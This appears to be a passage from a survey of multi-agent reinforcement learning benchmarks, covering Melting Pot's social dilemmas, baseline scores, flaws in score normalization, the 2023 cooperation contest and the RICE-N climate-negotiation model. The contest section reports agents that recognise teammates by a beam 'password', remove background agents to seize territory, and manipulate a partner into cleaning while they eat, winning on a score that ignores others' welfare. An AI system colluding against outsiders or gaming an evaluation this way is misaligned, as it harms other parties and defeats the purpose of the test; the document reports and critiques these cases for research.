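Clean Up has seven players in both versions. They get 1 point for each apple they collect in the orchard. Apples grow more slowly as pollution builds up in a nearby river. Players can clean the river with a short-range beam, but they have to leave the orchard to use it. They earn nothing for cleaning, and everyone benefits from the apples that follow, so the clean river is what economists call a public good.

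According to the documentation for an independent port of *Clean Up*, by default each step after the first 50 has a 50% chance of making another patch of river dirty, so a group that does nothing gets a new dirty patch every two steps on average. Apple growth falls to zero once the pollution level reaches 0.4. In this port, each player is also told how many others cleaned at the current step, which could help it decide whether to clean too.

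Having too many cleaners is also a problem, because ripe apples go uneaten. In the 2021 scenario that uses the stricter form of the conditional cleaner from the previous section, six focal agents play with one background agent that cleans only while at least two others do. As soon as two focal agents start cleaning, the background agent joins them, making three cleaners when the most efficient number is usually two.

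A focal agent might see three players at the river and reasonably go back to the orchard. The background agent then sees only one other cleaner and leaves too, and the one left cannot keep the river clean enough. The focal agents get more apples if all three players keep cleaning. They can only discover this by noticing how the background agent reacts to them, since their training partners may never have behaved that way.

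Other background agents alternate between cleaning and eating, switching every 250 steps in the 2021 version and every 200 in version 2.0. In one scenario these agents start by eating, so at first they look exactly like free riders. Focal agents that respond by refusing to clean for the rest of the episode will do badly. They would do better to clean while the others eat and then swap.

### Commons Harvest

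Commons Harvest tests restraint. Players again get 1 point for each apple, but an apple can grow back in an empty spot only if there are others within two squares. The chance that it does so at each step depends on how many there are. The average wait for a new apple is 1 divided by that chance, so small changes in the number of nearby apples greatly change the wait.

The example patch has five growing spots in the shape of a plus sign, so every spot is within two squares of every other. The last row of this table assumes that players pick each new apple as soon as it appears and pick no others.

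| Apples left in the patch | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of regrowth at each empty spot, per step** | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0 |
| **Average wait at that spot, in steps** | 40 | 40 | 200 | 1,000 | Never |
| **New apples from the whole patch, per 100 steps** | 2.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

The players do best if they leave three of the patch's five apples. They can pick two right away and then harvest about 50 more over a 1,000-step episode. If they pick all five, none grow back.

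A player alone in the orchard has no reason to take the last apple until the episode is almost over. When others are around, an apple left on the tree may go to someone else, so each player has a reason to take it first. One agent's restraint helps little unless the others also hold back or the agent can keep them away.

Players can use a beam to remove others for a time. The Open version of the game, which has no walls around the apples, has sixteen players in the 2021 suite. One scenario puts fourteen focal agents with two background agents that harvest carelessly and are quick to fire, and a harder one has ten focal agents and six of these background agents. The scenarios in version 2.0 have seven players, five of them focal. In both suites, the focal agents have to limit their own harvest and drive off background agents that come too close to a patch.

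Version 2.0 also includes a scenario in which the two careless harvesters never fire. Comparing an agent's scores in the two scenarios could help show whether it lacks restraint or just loses fights.

A weakness of the main score, the focal per-capita return, is that it ignores how equally the players share the total. This matters in the Closed version, where a single player can defend a room full of apples. The usual way to succeed there is for a few agents to occupy the rooms and shut everyone else out. Agapiou and colleagues point out that agents could in principle take turns in the rooms and harvest just as much, with far less inequality. They had never seen agents learn this, and doing so would not raise the focal per-capita return.

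### Allelopathic Harvest

Allelopathic Harvest has sixteen players and a field of 348 berry plants, with 116 each of red, green and blue at the start. Players can replant unripe berries in another colour. Berries ripen faster when more plants share their colour, so the group gains by agreeing on a single colour.

In version 2.0, eight players prefer red berries and eight prefer green. A player gets 2 points for a berry of its preferred colour and 1 for any other. The reward rule printed for the 2021 version gives 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, with no split in preferences.

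Each unripe berry has a chance of 0.000005 × *b* of ripening at each step, where *b* is the number of plants of its colour. An episode lasts 2,000 steps. With 116 plants of that colour, the chance is 0.00058 and the average wait is about 1,724 steps. If all 348 plants are the same colour, the chance is 0.00174 and the average wait is about 575 steps.

Suppose that players eat berries as soon as they ripen, share them equally and spend no time planting. With the original mixture of berries, each player would eat about 25 in an episode, worth about 34 points. In an all-red field, each would eat about 76, worth about 151 points to players who prefer red and about 76 to those who prefer green. So even the players who prefer green would earn more than twice as much as with the original mixture, though they would earn more still in an all-green field.

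This conflict resembles the one in Bach or Stravinsky, except that someone also has to do the planting. Planting takes time and brings no direct reward, so each player would rather leave it to others who share its taste. Players take on the colour they last planted, and eating a berry may turn them white, so the others can often tell who has contributed recently. Players can also punish one another with a beam. A first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second hit within 50 steps removes it for 25 more and deducts 10 points from its score.

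In one visitor scenario, four focal agents that prefer red join twelve background agents that plant green. The four can't make red the dominant colour, so they should plant green too. If they kept a quarter of the field red, it would ripen only 62.5% as fast as an all-green field (0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625), and all the agents would be worse off, including the four.

In the same game's resident mode, focal agents should defend their own convention instead of giving way. In version 2.0, fourteen focal agents meet two background agents that may plant the wrong colour, and the focal agents should use the beam to stop them. In the 2021 version, a single background agent keeps planting green among focal agents that prefer red. A population that always gives way would do well as visitors but lose its own convention as residents, and one that never gives way would have the reverse problem.

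### What version 2.0 added, and what is missing

The 2021 suite had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Version 2.0 has over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios, and fully supports players with different roles. One of the additions, Daycare, gives the two players different knowledge and abilities. The child can eat only one kind of fruit and can't reach the trees. The parent can reach everything but can't tell which fruit the child likes. The child has to show what it wants by repeatedly trying to pick that fruit, and the parent earns nothing while the child is having a tantrum.

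Players in Melting Pot can't explain themselves or make promises in words. The 2021 paper also lists turn-based games and games that involve physics among its omissions. Leibo and colleagues hoped to measure how agents would behave with unfamiliar people, but all the background players are programs.

Melting Pot tests agents with unfamiliar partners but deliberately keeps the physical environment familiar. An agent could therefore do well in every Clean Up scenario and still fail if the river were in a different place.

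Some research uses Melting Pot's games without testing agents with unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024), which presents a method for agents that communicate while learning, trains and tests them on four of the games and explicitly leaves out the test scenarios. It also gives each player the sum of all players' rewards, which removes any conflict of interest. The results are evidence about coordination within a team, but they don't measure social generalization.

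### Who counts as a stranger

The people who designed the games also made the background agents. These agents use learning methods and network designs similar to those of the agents that Leibo and colleagues tested, and many play roles familiar from game theory, such as the free rider or the player who never forgives. A reasonable objection is that an agent could learn to handle these partners and still fail with a person, or with an agent from a company that trains its systems quite differently.

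The 2023 contest partly supports the objection. Its organisers built scenarios that the entrants had never seen, but Trivedi and colleagues later suspected these were more like the practice scenarios than they intended.

Axelrod's tournaments avoided the problem because other people submitted the strategies. But the opponents in a tournament change every time, so scores from different years are hard to compare. A fixed set of background agents gives everyone the same test, but because the agents are public, only honesty keeps researchers from training against them.

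Researchers who choose their own test partners face the same objection, perhaps more strongly. *PopGen* (2026), which studies how to train agents to work with new partners, uses four hand-designed partners in each of its environments. They include a hunter that pursues only stags and a cook that starts the soup but never serves it. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) selects twelve partners from a larger pool for each layout of its two kitchen games. For Melting Pot, it uses the official background agents, which avoids having researchers choose the partners that test their own method.

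*CooT* (2025), which introduces another method for coordinating with new partners, measured how much its test partners differed from its training partners. It took agents trained to be the best match for a partner in one group and paired them with partners from the other group. These agents did badly, which suggests that the test partners required different behaviour. The same check could show which Melting Pot scenarios are new to a given population.

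*CooT* also repeated its evaluation with two more randomly drawn sets of partners, and the relative performance of the methods it compared was similar. This suggests that the results did not depend much on which partners were drawn. It does less to address the objection to Melting Pot, because redrawing partners does not change who designed them or which behaviours the designers included.

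## What agents have scored on Melting Pot, and what the scores mean

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms when they released Melting Pot in 2021, and Agapiou and colleagues ran updated versions of the same three on the larger suite in 2022. These experiments are now old, and both groups offered them as a baseline for others to beat. But they cover the whole suite, unlike most later work, and the 2021 paper lists the raw rewards, so readers can check what the summary scores mean.

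### Selfish and prosocial agents in 2021

A3C was a standard reinforcement learning method. V-MPO was newer and did very well on single-agent tasks. OPRE was the only one of the three designed for games with several agents. Each algorithm had a selfish version, which learned from its own reward, and a prosocial version, which learned from the group's average reward. Zero-sum games had no prosocial version, since the average is always zero. Every agent trained for a billion steps, or about a million episodes in most worlds. Each version had only one training run per world, so small differences between scores mean little.

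The table shows the focal per-capita return for OPRE in four games.

| Game | Partners | Selfish OPRE | Prosocial OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag Hunt** | Training partners | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| **Stag Hunt** | Mostly stag hunters | 34.1 | 16.4 |
| **Stag Hunt** | Mostly hare hunters | 26.4 | 2.4 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | Training partners | 7.1 | 22.8 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | Seven agents that always cooperate | 28.2 | 5.5 |
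| **Commons Harvest: Open** | Training partners | 16.2 | 64.0 |
| **Commons Harvest: Open** | Two careless harvesters join | 16.1 | 23.7 |
| **Commons Harvest: Open** | Six careless harvesters join | 16.7 | 10.4 |
| **Clean Up** | Training partners | 0.0 | 72.8 |
| **Clean Up** | Three free riders join | 0.0 | 18.7 |

In all four games, the prosocial agents did better than the selfish ones when they played with the partners they had trained with. But in Stag Hunt, a prosocial agent that joined seven hare hunters got only 2.4 points, not much more than the 1.3 an agent acting at random got. Leibo and colleagues explain that the prosocial agents had trained only with cooperators and so learned only to cooperate, which let defectors exploit them.

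That can't be the whole explanation, because the prosocial agents also did badly with cooperative strangers. They scored 16.4 among stag hunters, half as much as the selfish agents, and 5.5 among partners that always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One possible reason is that a prosocial agent's own payoff is only an eighth of the average reward in an eight-player game. Most of its reward comes from encounters between other players, so it may never learn to seek out encounters of its own. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem, and Leibo and colleagues suggest it as a general reason the prosocial versions scored lower overall.

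In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish agents got four times as much from partners that always cooperate as they did from one another, presumably by defecting on them. They also got 46.8 among the seven agents that stop cooperating after two defections, where prosocial agents got 7.5. A high score in this scenario is weak evidence that an agent cooperated, because an agent that defected twice on each of the seven before they turned against it would collect 4 points fourteen times, or 56 in all.

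In Commons Harvest, the selfish agents got about 16 points regardless of their partners. Agents moving at random got 30 when the whole group did so, probably because they picked apples too slowly to destroy the orchard. So a billion steps of selfish training left the group worse off than no training would have. The prosocial agents learned restraint, but two careless harvesters in a group of sixteen cut their reward by almost two thirds, and with six they did worse than the selfish agents.

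Clean Up was the clearest success for prosocial training. All three selfish algorithms scored zero with their training partners, while the prosocial versions scored between 37 and 189. The selfish algorithms could pick apples, since selfish OPRE scored about 331 when it visited a group that cleaned the river, but none had learned to clean it themselves.

Prosocial V-MPO got the highest of these scores, 189, but only 28 when three free riders joined and 14 when every player ran a copy of the same policy. The score of 14 suggests that its agents had split into cleaners and eaters, which Melting Pot is designed to penalise. The score of 28 is therefore hard to interpret, because the agents may have stopped cleaning in response to the free riders, or the random draw may have picked too few cleaners.

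Some selfish agents also did well in training but failed in tests. In Territory: Rooms, where each player starts in a separate room and earns rewards by claiming walls, selfish OPRE scored 220 with its training partners and 6 as a visitor among eight aggressive agents. An agent that had trained in that scenario scored 273, so a high score was possible. In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, where players carry molecules to keep two reactions going, the same algorithm scored 238 in training and 1.5 when all players were copies of one policy.

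Across the suite, prosocial agents scored lower on average than selfish ones, but their partners from the background population usually earned more. The main score leaves out this benefit, so ranking algorithms by that score alone could favour the wrong ones if the purpose is to find agents that people would want to share a world with.

### A different ranking in 2022

Agapiou and colleagues ran each algorithm three times in each world. They renamed their version of A3C to ACB, for Actor-Critic Baseline, because it differed so much from the original method. On average ACB did best, followed by V-MPO and then OPRE. In 2021 V-MPO had done best, followed by OPRE and then A3C.

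Their main explanation is that in 2021 V-MPO already had PopArt, a component that rescales rewards, while the other two algorithms received it only for the second round. Rescaling matters because rewards vary enormously between Melting Pot worlds, which makes it hard to train agents in all of them with the same settings. Agapiou and colleagues also changed the training hardware and added many scenarios, and they had not tuned any of the algorithms carefully. The ranking is therefore poor evidence about which algorithm is better at learning to cooperate.

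Prosocial agents again had lower scores overall, and again only they did significantly better than random in Clean Up. But this time they also did best in Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma and two versions of Commons Harvest. The Stag Hunt result reverses the best-known finding of 2021, which is a reason not to conclude that prosocial agents are exploitable in general. There is no way to tell what caused the reversal, because the algorithms, the scenarios and at least some of the rules had changed.

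Agents of every kind scored close to random in the cooking games, the rock-paper-scissors games and a team game of capture the flag. The cooking results are the most informative of these because the players have no conflict of interest. In 2021, none of the agents earned any reward in the cooking games with their training partners. They failed to learn the recipe and coordinate the steps, so their scores can't be used to judge whether they would have been willing to cooperate.

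### How normalization misleads

A return of 50 may be excellent in one world and terrible in another, so both papers convert returns to a common scale before averaging them. For each scenario, the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1:

score = (agent's return − worst return) / (best return − worst return)

An agent that acts at random usually sets the bottom of the scale, and an *exploiter* usually sets the top. An exploiter trains directly on the test scenario, which the agents under test may not do. The score is meant to show how far an agent has come from knowing nothing towards the best possible result, but in practice either end of the scale can be in the wrong place.

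In Coins, the bottom of the scoring scale is too low. Two players share a room in which coins appear in two colours, one for each player. In the version described in *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If both players take every coin they can reach, on average half of the coins they take will be the other player's colour. Each coin then adds 1 point for the player who takes it and subtracts an average of 1 point from the other, so both end up near zero. If they take only their own colour, both score well.

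None of the algorithms that Agapiou and colleagues tested learned to cooperate in Coins, yet all of them got high normalized scores because the random agent they were compared with had a large negative return. The random agent may have done so badly because it collected few coins while its partner took many coins of the random agent's colour.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the random agent gets −200, the best agent gets 20, and an agent that always defects gets 0. The defector's score is

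(0 − (−200)) / (20 − (−200)) = 200 / 220 ≈ 0.91.

If the random agent had got −20 instead, the same defector would have scored 20 / 40 = 0.5 for identical behaviour. A better scale for this game would put mutual defection at 0 and mutual cooperation at 1, so the defector would get 0. This requires knowing the payoffs for both outcomes, which is easy in Coins and much harder in a game like Allelopathic Harvest.

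The cooking games show a related problem with real data. In one 2021 scenario with a competent chef, a random agent got a return of 247.8 because the chef did most of the cooking. The best agent got 268.0, and the worst, selfish V-MPO, got 161.5, perhaps because it got in the chef's way. By the formula above, the random agent therefore scores (247.8 − 161.5) / (268.0 − 161.5), or about 0.81. In one cooking scenario in version 2.0, the random agent did better than all the trained ones, which Agapiou and colleagues attribute to its staying out of the way.

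The top of the scale is unreliable because exploiters sometimes perform poorly. Although they practise on the test itself, they learn only from their own individual rewards, which is a poor way to learn a game that requires cooperation. In the Clean Up scenario with three free riders, the exploiters got zero and prosocial V-MPO got 28.4. Prosocial V-MPO was the best agent, so it sets the top of the scale and scores a perfect 1, even though it earned less than a sixth of what it did with its training partners.

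Exploiters can also fail because their opponents are too strong for a beginner to learn from. In King of the Hill, a zero-sum game between two teams, an exploiter got −991 against a team that selfish V-MPO beat with a return of 628. V-MPO had trained against opponents that improved as it did, while the exploiter started against experts and nearly always lost. Agapiou and colleagues list sixteen scenarios in which the exploiter did no better than random, although they fixed five of these by training another exploiter with a different algorithm. They acknowledge that scores in the other eleven look artificially high.

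Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share rewards among themselves might give a better upper bound in cooperative games. This would probably help in Clean Up, but the bound would still be only the best that one algorithm learned to do. A normalized score of 0.9 means an agent came close to the best agent in the comparison, which may itself have performed badly.

### The 2023 contest

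In 2023, Trivedi and colleagues ran a contest in which outside teams built agents for Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, Territory: Rooms and the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix. More than 600 people took part, and 73 teams submitted agents in the first phase, when they could practise on 22 public scenarios.

The organisers then prepared 51 new scenarios and kept the code and the details of the background agents secret. For ten days, teams could submit agents to 12 of these scenarios, see their scores and make changes. Each of the 23 teams that reached the final then chose up to three submissions, which the organisers ran on all 51 scenarios with 80 episodes per submission. The teams had therefore already seen their scores on almost a quarter of the final scenarios, though they never saw the background agents.

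Eight of the 23 finalists scored above 1. That was meant to show that they had beaten the best baseline, but it is not quite clear what they had beaten, because the paper describes the scale in two ways. In one passage, the ends of the scale are set by the best and worst baselines in the version 2.0 paper, and in another they are set by the exploiters and a random policy.

The entry that came first was a set of four hand-written programs, one for each game, and used no learning. Its description matches the entry from a team called Marlshmallows. In Clean Up, its agents first line up at the west wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water become cleaners and the others eat apples for the rest of the episode. A cleaner goes to eat if it has seen no dirt for a while or if enough other players are in the water, and comes back when it sees no apples.

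This is a neat way to divide work among randomly drawn agents. Another hand-written entry in the top six, from the team monkey_king, used a similar line-up and adjusted the roles to the number of teammates it found.

In Territory: Rooms, the agents that won the cooperation contest turn and fire a harmless beam in a set sequence at the start. They treat any neighbour that does not do the same as a stranger. When two players first see each other later, they fire the beam again as a kind of password. The agents then try to remove strangers from the game and take their territory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they head for the red items, which stand for defection, and collect green ones only if they can see no red.

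Trivedi and colleagues watched videos of the top entries and found several cases of focal agents cooperating at the expense of background agents. In one, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then peacefully shared its territory. In a Clean Up scenario, focal agents recognised one another by lining up, did just enough cleaning to make a background agent start, and then ate apples while it worked. High-scoring teams often left the background agents with low rewards, and the problem was worst with hand-written policies.

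### Strengths hidden by the average

To help explain the rankings, the organisers labelled every scenario with the demands it makes, such as defending oneself or adapting to a majority. They then used a statistical model to estimate how well each of eight submissions could meet each demand, based on its scores on the 51 scenarios.

The top-ranked submission was good at visiting unfamiliar groups, at defence and at flexibility, but was the worst of the eight in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Another submission was weak almost everywhere but the best in Allelopathic Harvest. For seven of the eight, these profiles predicted scores on held-out scenarios better than the team's average did, and for the eighth they did equally well. The evidence is thin, because each test held out only a tenth of the 51 scenarios, or about five. Still, it supports the organisers' view that a single overall score leaves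 out a lot. The top two teams had excelled in a few of the games and done very badly in others.

The organisers had expected entrants to use reinforcement learning and assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between teammates and strangers, so they had not prepared for entrants who programmed their agents to do so. They now think that ranking teams separately in each game would have stopped anyone from winning by doing well in only a few. They would also add other measures of social welfare to the score, so that harming the background agents would lower a team's score.

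### What a hand-written winner implies

Melting Pot could still measure cooperation even though a program without any learning won the contest, since tit-for-tat was also written by hand. How a program gets its points matters more. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat can never finish ahead of its partner, so it can only do well in a tournament by getting partners to cooperate and sharing the gains. The contest winner could score well while its partners got little.

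The score is mainly to blame for this. monkey_king's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma looked for cooperation and switched to defection only after several partners had defected on it, so people can write reciprocity into a program if they want to. MeltingTeam, which used reinforcement learning, thought it would be best to cooperate with its own agents and defect on everyone else. It could not get its agents to tell the two groups apart, so it trained them simply to cooperate. A better learning method might have discovered the same passwords that the winners wrote by hand.

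A second concern is that the contest partly measured the programmers' ability rather than the agents'. The winners studied four games with fairly simple rules, watched their agents fail, and corrected the programs, so much of the social understanding was the programmers' own. Trivedi and colleagues think trained agents might have done better if the rules had been harder to work out.

But the learning entries also relied on human knowledge of the games. One team gave its agents extra reward for planting red berries and for removing players who planted other colours, which in effect chose the group's convention for them. Another rewarded its agents directly for cleaning the river. Both teams had therefore solved part of the social dilemma before training began.

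The organisers define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and with many kinds of partner. The contest score measures how well agents achieve their own goals with some variety of partners, but it leaves out social welfare, and four games known in advance are not a wide range of environments. To separate the agents' ability from that of their designers, a contest could collect the teams' training code and run it on a game that none of the teams had seen. Neither a hand-written program for Clean Up nor a reward for planting red berries would help in that game.

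### Newer results from the training worlds

Progress on Melting Pot has been slow partly because the games take a long time to run. Guo and colleagues rebuilt nine social dilemmas, most of them from Melting Pot 2.0, so that thousands of copies can run at once on a graphics processor. A billion steps of Coins took under 3 hours in their version, compared with about 150 to 1,300 hours in the original on the same machine, depending on the training software. Agents in the new version receive a grid of numbers that identify the objects around them, so they don't have to learn to recognise objects from pixels.

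This speed made it practical to test settings between the extremes of selfish and prosocial training. Guo and colleagues varied the weight an agent gives each other player's reward relative to its own. At a weight of 0 the agent is selfish, and at 1 it weights all players' rewards equally. With seven players and a weight of one half, an agent keeps 25% of its own reward and receives 12.5% of each other player's. The table shows the average returns in five of the games.

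| Game | Weight 0 (selfish) | Weight ½ | Weight 1 (equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coins** | 39 | 162 | 164 |
| **Commons Harvest: Open** | 67 | 283 | 420 |
| **Clean Up** | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |
| **Gift Refinement** | 105 | 299 | 505 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 144 | 260 | 227 |

Selfish agents still get nothing in Clean Up. But agents that share rewards now learn to cooperate in Coins, which none of the 2022 algorithms managed. When the rewards are weighted equally, the return almost exactly matches the number of coins agents collected of their own colour, which suggests they had nearly stopped taking each other's coins.

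Agents did best in Clean Up when they kept some preference for their own reward. The results varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 340 at a weight of one half, but the gap between 1,780 and 970 is large. The agents cleaned about the same amount of river in both cases, so the additional reward probably came from better harvesting. Guo and colleagues suggest that an agent that shares everything equally has trouble telling which of its own actions led to reward. This fits the 2021 paper's idea that successful agents will have to balance selfishness and prosociality, though the right balance clearly depends on the game. In Gift Refinement and the open orchard, anything less than equal weights reduced the return.

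These returns come from the training worlds, without Melting Pot's held-out partners, so they are comparable to the "training partners" rows of the 2021 results, not the test scores. The two kinds of result can differ widely. In the 2021 experiments, prosocial agents that did very well together in the orchard lost most of their advantage when two strangers joined.

Guo and colleagues mixed agents from different training runs to draw Schelling diagrams, combining cooperators trained on a shared reward with defectors trained on their individual rewards. In the open orchard, a single defector did severe damage. It took the last apple in each patch, and the cooperators tended to respond by holding back even more.

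## RICE-N: climate agreements among many regions

Researchers mostly use RICE-N to compare negotiation rules. They keep the learning method the same and look for rules that lead self-interested regions to cut their emissions. A good result is therefore evidence about a type of climate agreement more than about the agents. In the Melting Pot contest, by contrast, the organisers fixed the games and teams competed to build the best agents.

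### Integrated assessment models

RICE-N is an integrated assessment model, a simulation that joins a model of the economy to a model of the climate. Production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces what the economy can produce. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies* (2025) traces these models back to DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus introduced in 1992 and which earned him a Nobel Prize. The US government has used DICE to estimate the social cost of carbon, meaning the benefit to society of emitting less carbon dioxide.

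DICE treats the world as a single economy. A regional version, RICE, divides it into 12 regions, and a more recent one, RICE50+, has 57. Economists normally use these models to evaluate policies or calculate the best one for a given goal. The results show what a policy would achieve if every region followed it, but not whether each region would want to.

RICE-N keeps the basic economic and climate equations but puts a learning agent in charge of each region. The 2022 version by Zhang and colleagues has 27 regions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, learning suits this problem because there is no central planner, the regions see only part of the situation, and the number of possible combinations of offers is enormous. But learning agents may reach a different result if their training starts from different random numbers, whereas a conventional solver is guaranteed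 to find the optimum and finds the same one on every run.

### What a region chooses

A standard simulation covers a century in five-year steps. At every step the regions first negotiate. Each then chooses:

- how much of its output to save and invest
- what share of its emissions to avoid, which is its *mitigation rate*
- how much to import from each other region
- what tariff to charge on each other region's goods

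The 2022 version also lets a region limit its exports.

A region's production *Y* depends on its technology *A*, capital *K* and labour *L*:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ)

The exponent γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much capital matters compared with labour. Saving more today gives a region more capital later, so it also produces more and, unless it changes its mitigation rate, emits more. Its emissions are

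*E* = σ × (1 − μ) × *Y*,

where σ is the carbon that each unit of production would normally emit and μ is the mitigation rate. A region with μ = 0.4 avoids 40% of its emissions.

The simulation adds up the emissions of all the regions, and this total is the only way in which their economies affect the climate. Some of the carbon moves into the oceans and the rest stays in the air. If *M* is the carbon in the atmosphere and *M*₀ is the amount before industrialisation, the extra warming effect is

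*F* = η × log₂(*M* / *M*₀),

plus a contribution from other gases. Each doubling of atmospheric carbon therefore adds the same amount, η. The temperature takes decades to catch up, because the oceans absorb much of the heat.

Warming then feeds back into the economy. *Exploring Global Climate Cooperation through AI* (2023) gives the output left after climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions as

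*Q* = *D* × (1 − Λ) × *Y*.

The damage factor *D* is 1 when there is no warming and falls as the temperature *T* rises. In DICE's usual form it is roughly 1 / (1 + *a*₁*T* + *a*₂*T*²). The cost share Λ rises faster than the mitigation rate, so avoiding the last tenth of a region's emissions costs much more than avoiding the first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region could produce 100 units, that warming reduces this by 2%, and that the region spends 2% of what remains on cutting emissions. Its output is 0.98 × 0.98 × 100 = 96.04. If it invests a quarter of that and exports 10 units, it has 62.03 left to consume at home. If it had cut no emissions, it would have 63.50. Cutting emissions therefore reduces its consumption by 1.47 units now, in return for a slightly cooler climate that every region will share later.

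Imports add to consumption, though not one for one, because the model treats foreign goods as imperfect substitutes for domestic ones. The region's reward depends on its consumption per person, *c*:

*u*(*c*) = (*c*^(1 − α) − 1) / (1 − α)

A positive α makes additional consumption worth less to people who already consume a lot. With α = 2, for example, raising consumption from 1 to 2 units per person adds 0.5 to the reward, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds about 0.009.

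### Why a region gains little by cutting alone

Suppose there are 27 identical regions. An emissions cut costs the region that makes it *c* and brings the world a total benefit of *b*, shared equally among the regions. The region receives *b*/27, so it gains from its own cut only if *b* is greater than 27*c*. The world as a whole gains whenever *b* is greater than *c*. When *b* is between *c* and 27*c*, every region would gain if they all made the cut, but each does better by leaving it to the others.

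If *c* = 10 and *b* = 54, each cut gives every region 2 points, so a region that cuts alone loses 8 while the world gains 44. The table uses the same two lines as the Schelling diagram described earlier.

| Other regions that cut | 0 | 5 | 13 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Return from cutting** | −8 | 2 | 18 | 44 |
| **Return from not cutting** | 0 | 10 | 26 | 52 |

A region always gets 8 more points by not cutting emissions, so both greed and fear are reasons not to cut. If only five regions cut, they break even and the other 22 get 10 points each.

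The regions in RICE-N differ in size, which changes the calculation. A region that received a fifth of the world's benefit would get 10.8 points from a cut costing 10, so it would cut without any agreement. Small regions could also gain by acting together. Nine of the identical regions would jointly get 18 points from each cut, and any group of six or more would gain if all its members cut.

*Explore the possibility of advancing climate negotiations on the basis of regional trade organizations* (Dai, 2023) is interesting partly for this reason. It proposes that existing trade groups negotiate in RICE-N. The groups would resemble customs unions, but members would also have to meet a required mitigation rate. Each member would still save 8 points by cheating, so the group would need a way to enforce the rate. Limiting cheaters' access to the group's market might work.

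### Bilateral Negotiation

In the first of the two protocols, Bilateral Negotiation, every region sends an offer to every other region. Each offer contains the mitigation rate the sender promises for itself and the rate it requests from the recipient. The recipient accepts or rejects both rates together. Each region must then meet the highest rate set for it in any accepted offer, whether it sent or received that offer.

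*AI4GCC* (Renting, Wozny and colleagues, 2023) uses a version with ten levels for each choice, so level 5 for mitigation means a rate of 50%. With three regions, a round might go like this.

| Offer | Sender promises | Sender requests | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A to B** | 4 | 5 | Accepts |
| **A to C** | 3 | 6 | Rejects |
| **B to A** | 3 | 6 | Rejects |
| **B to C** | 2 | 4 | Accepts |
| **C to A** | 2 | 5 | Accepts |
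| **C to B** | 6 | 6 | Rejects |

A promised 4 to B and agreed to 5 when C asked, so it must choose at least 5. B agreed to 5 and promised 2, so it must also choose at least 5. C agreed to 4 and promised 2, so it must choose at least 4. Each region may cut more than its minimum.

A region can reject an unfavourable offer, and if it accepts several, it has to meet only the highest commitment, not their sum. Once region A has agreed to level 5, promising level 4 to another region requires no further cut. It can therefore use one cut to obtain concessions from several regions, which makes cooperation easier than a series of separate payments would.

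### Basic Club

A climate club is a group of countries that agree to limit emissions and charge tariffs on goods from countries outside the group. Nordhaus proposed the idea in 2015 as a remedy for free riding. The second protocol, Basic Club, combines a climate club with the European Union's carbon border adjustment, which charges importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods.

Tariffs can change the incentives. In the example with 27 regions, a region saves 8 points by not cutting. Suppose each club member's tariff costs an outsider half a point. A region then gains by joining if there are more than 16 members already, because it avoids over 8 points of tariffs. With fewer than 16, it is better off staying out, and the existing members would be better off leaving. The game now resembles the Stag Hunt, with one equilibrium in which nobody joins and another in which everyone does.

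This simple version leaves out what tariffs cost the members and the possibility that outsiders retaliate. It still shows that a club depends on tariffs that hurt outsiders enough, and on enough members to impose them.

Renting and Wozny's team first developed the protocol as a competition entry, described in a companion paper with the same main title, *AI4GCC* (2023). In that version, every region proposes a mitigation level every five years, and the regions accept or reject one another's proposals. Each region then commits to the highest level it has accepted. Regions with the same commitment form a club, so there can be several clubs at once.

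Suppose regions A, B, C and D propose levels 9, 7, 4 and 2, and each accepts its own proposal. B also accepts A's proposal, C accepts B's and D accepts C's, but they reject anything higher. A and B are then in a club at level 9, while C has committed to 7 and D to 4.

A and B must then charge a minimum tariff on goods from C and D. The minimum is higher for exporters that cut less. In *AI4GCC*'s example, a level-9 club charges a member of a level-7 club a tariff of at least 3, which fits a rule of 10 minus the exporter's level. By that rule, A, B and C would each charge D at least 6. Members also face a cap on the tariffs they can charge regions that cut at least as much as they do, so A can't respond to B's cooperation with a punitive tariff.

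The survey describes the 2025 protocol's tariff a little differently, as proportional to the gap between the club's rate and the outsider's. Under the 10-minus-level rule, a region at level 4 faces a tariff of at least 6 from a club at level 5, though it is only one level short. A tariff based on the gap would be small for that region and much larger for one that cut nothing.

### Agreements that regions cannot break

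The simulator enforces agreements with an *action mask*, which removes forbidden actions from a region's choices. A region that has committed to level 5 can't select level 4. The 2022 version of Bilateral Negotiation works this way, and agreements in the 2023 version of Basic Club also restrict regions' later actions.

RICE-N assumes compliance and tests only whether regions make agreements. Its agents never have to decide whether to keep a promise, whereas players of Diplomacy with negotiation face that decision every turn. Countries face it too, since they set their own pledges under the Paris Agreement and no authority can force them to meet their targets.

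Basic Club also takes away part of the decision to punish, because members have to charge the minimum tariff even if they would rather leave punishment to other members. In voluntary systems, punishment is often a second social dilemma, because everyone benefits when a free rider changes its behaviour but only the punisher bears the burden of punishing. Hughes and colleagues' agents could avoid that burden by not firing their beam.

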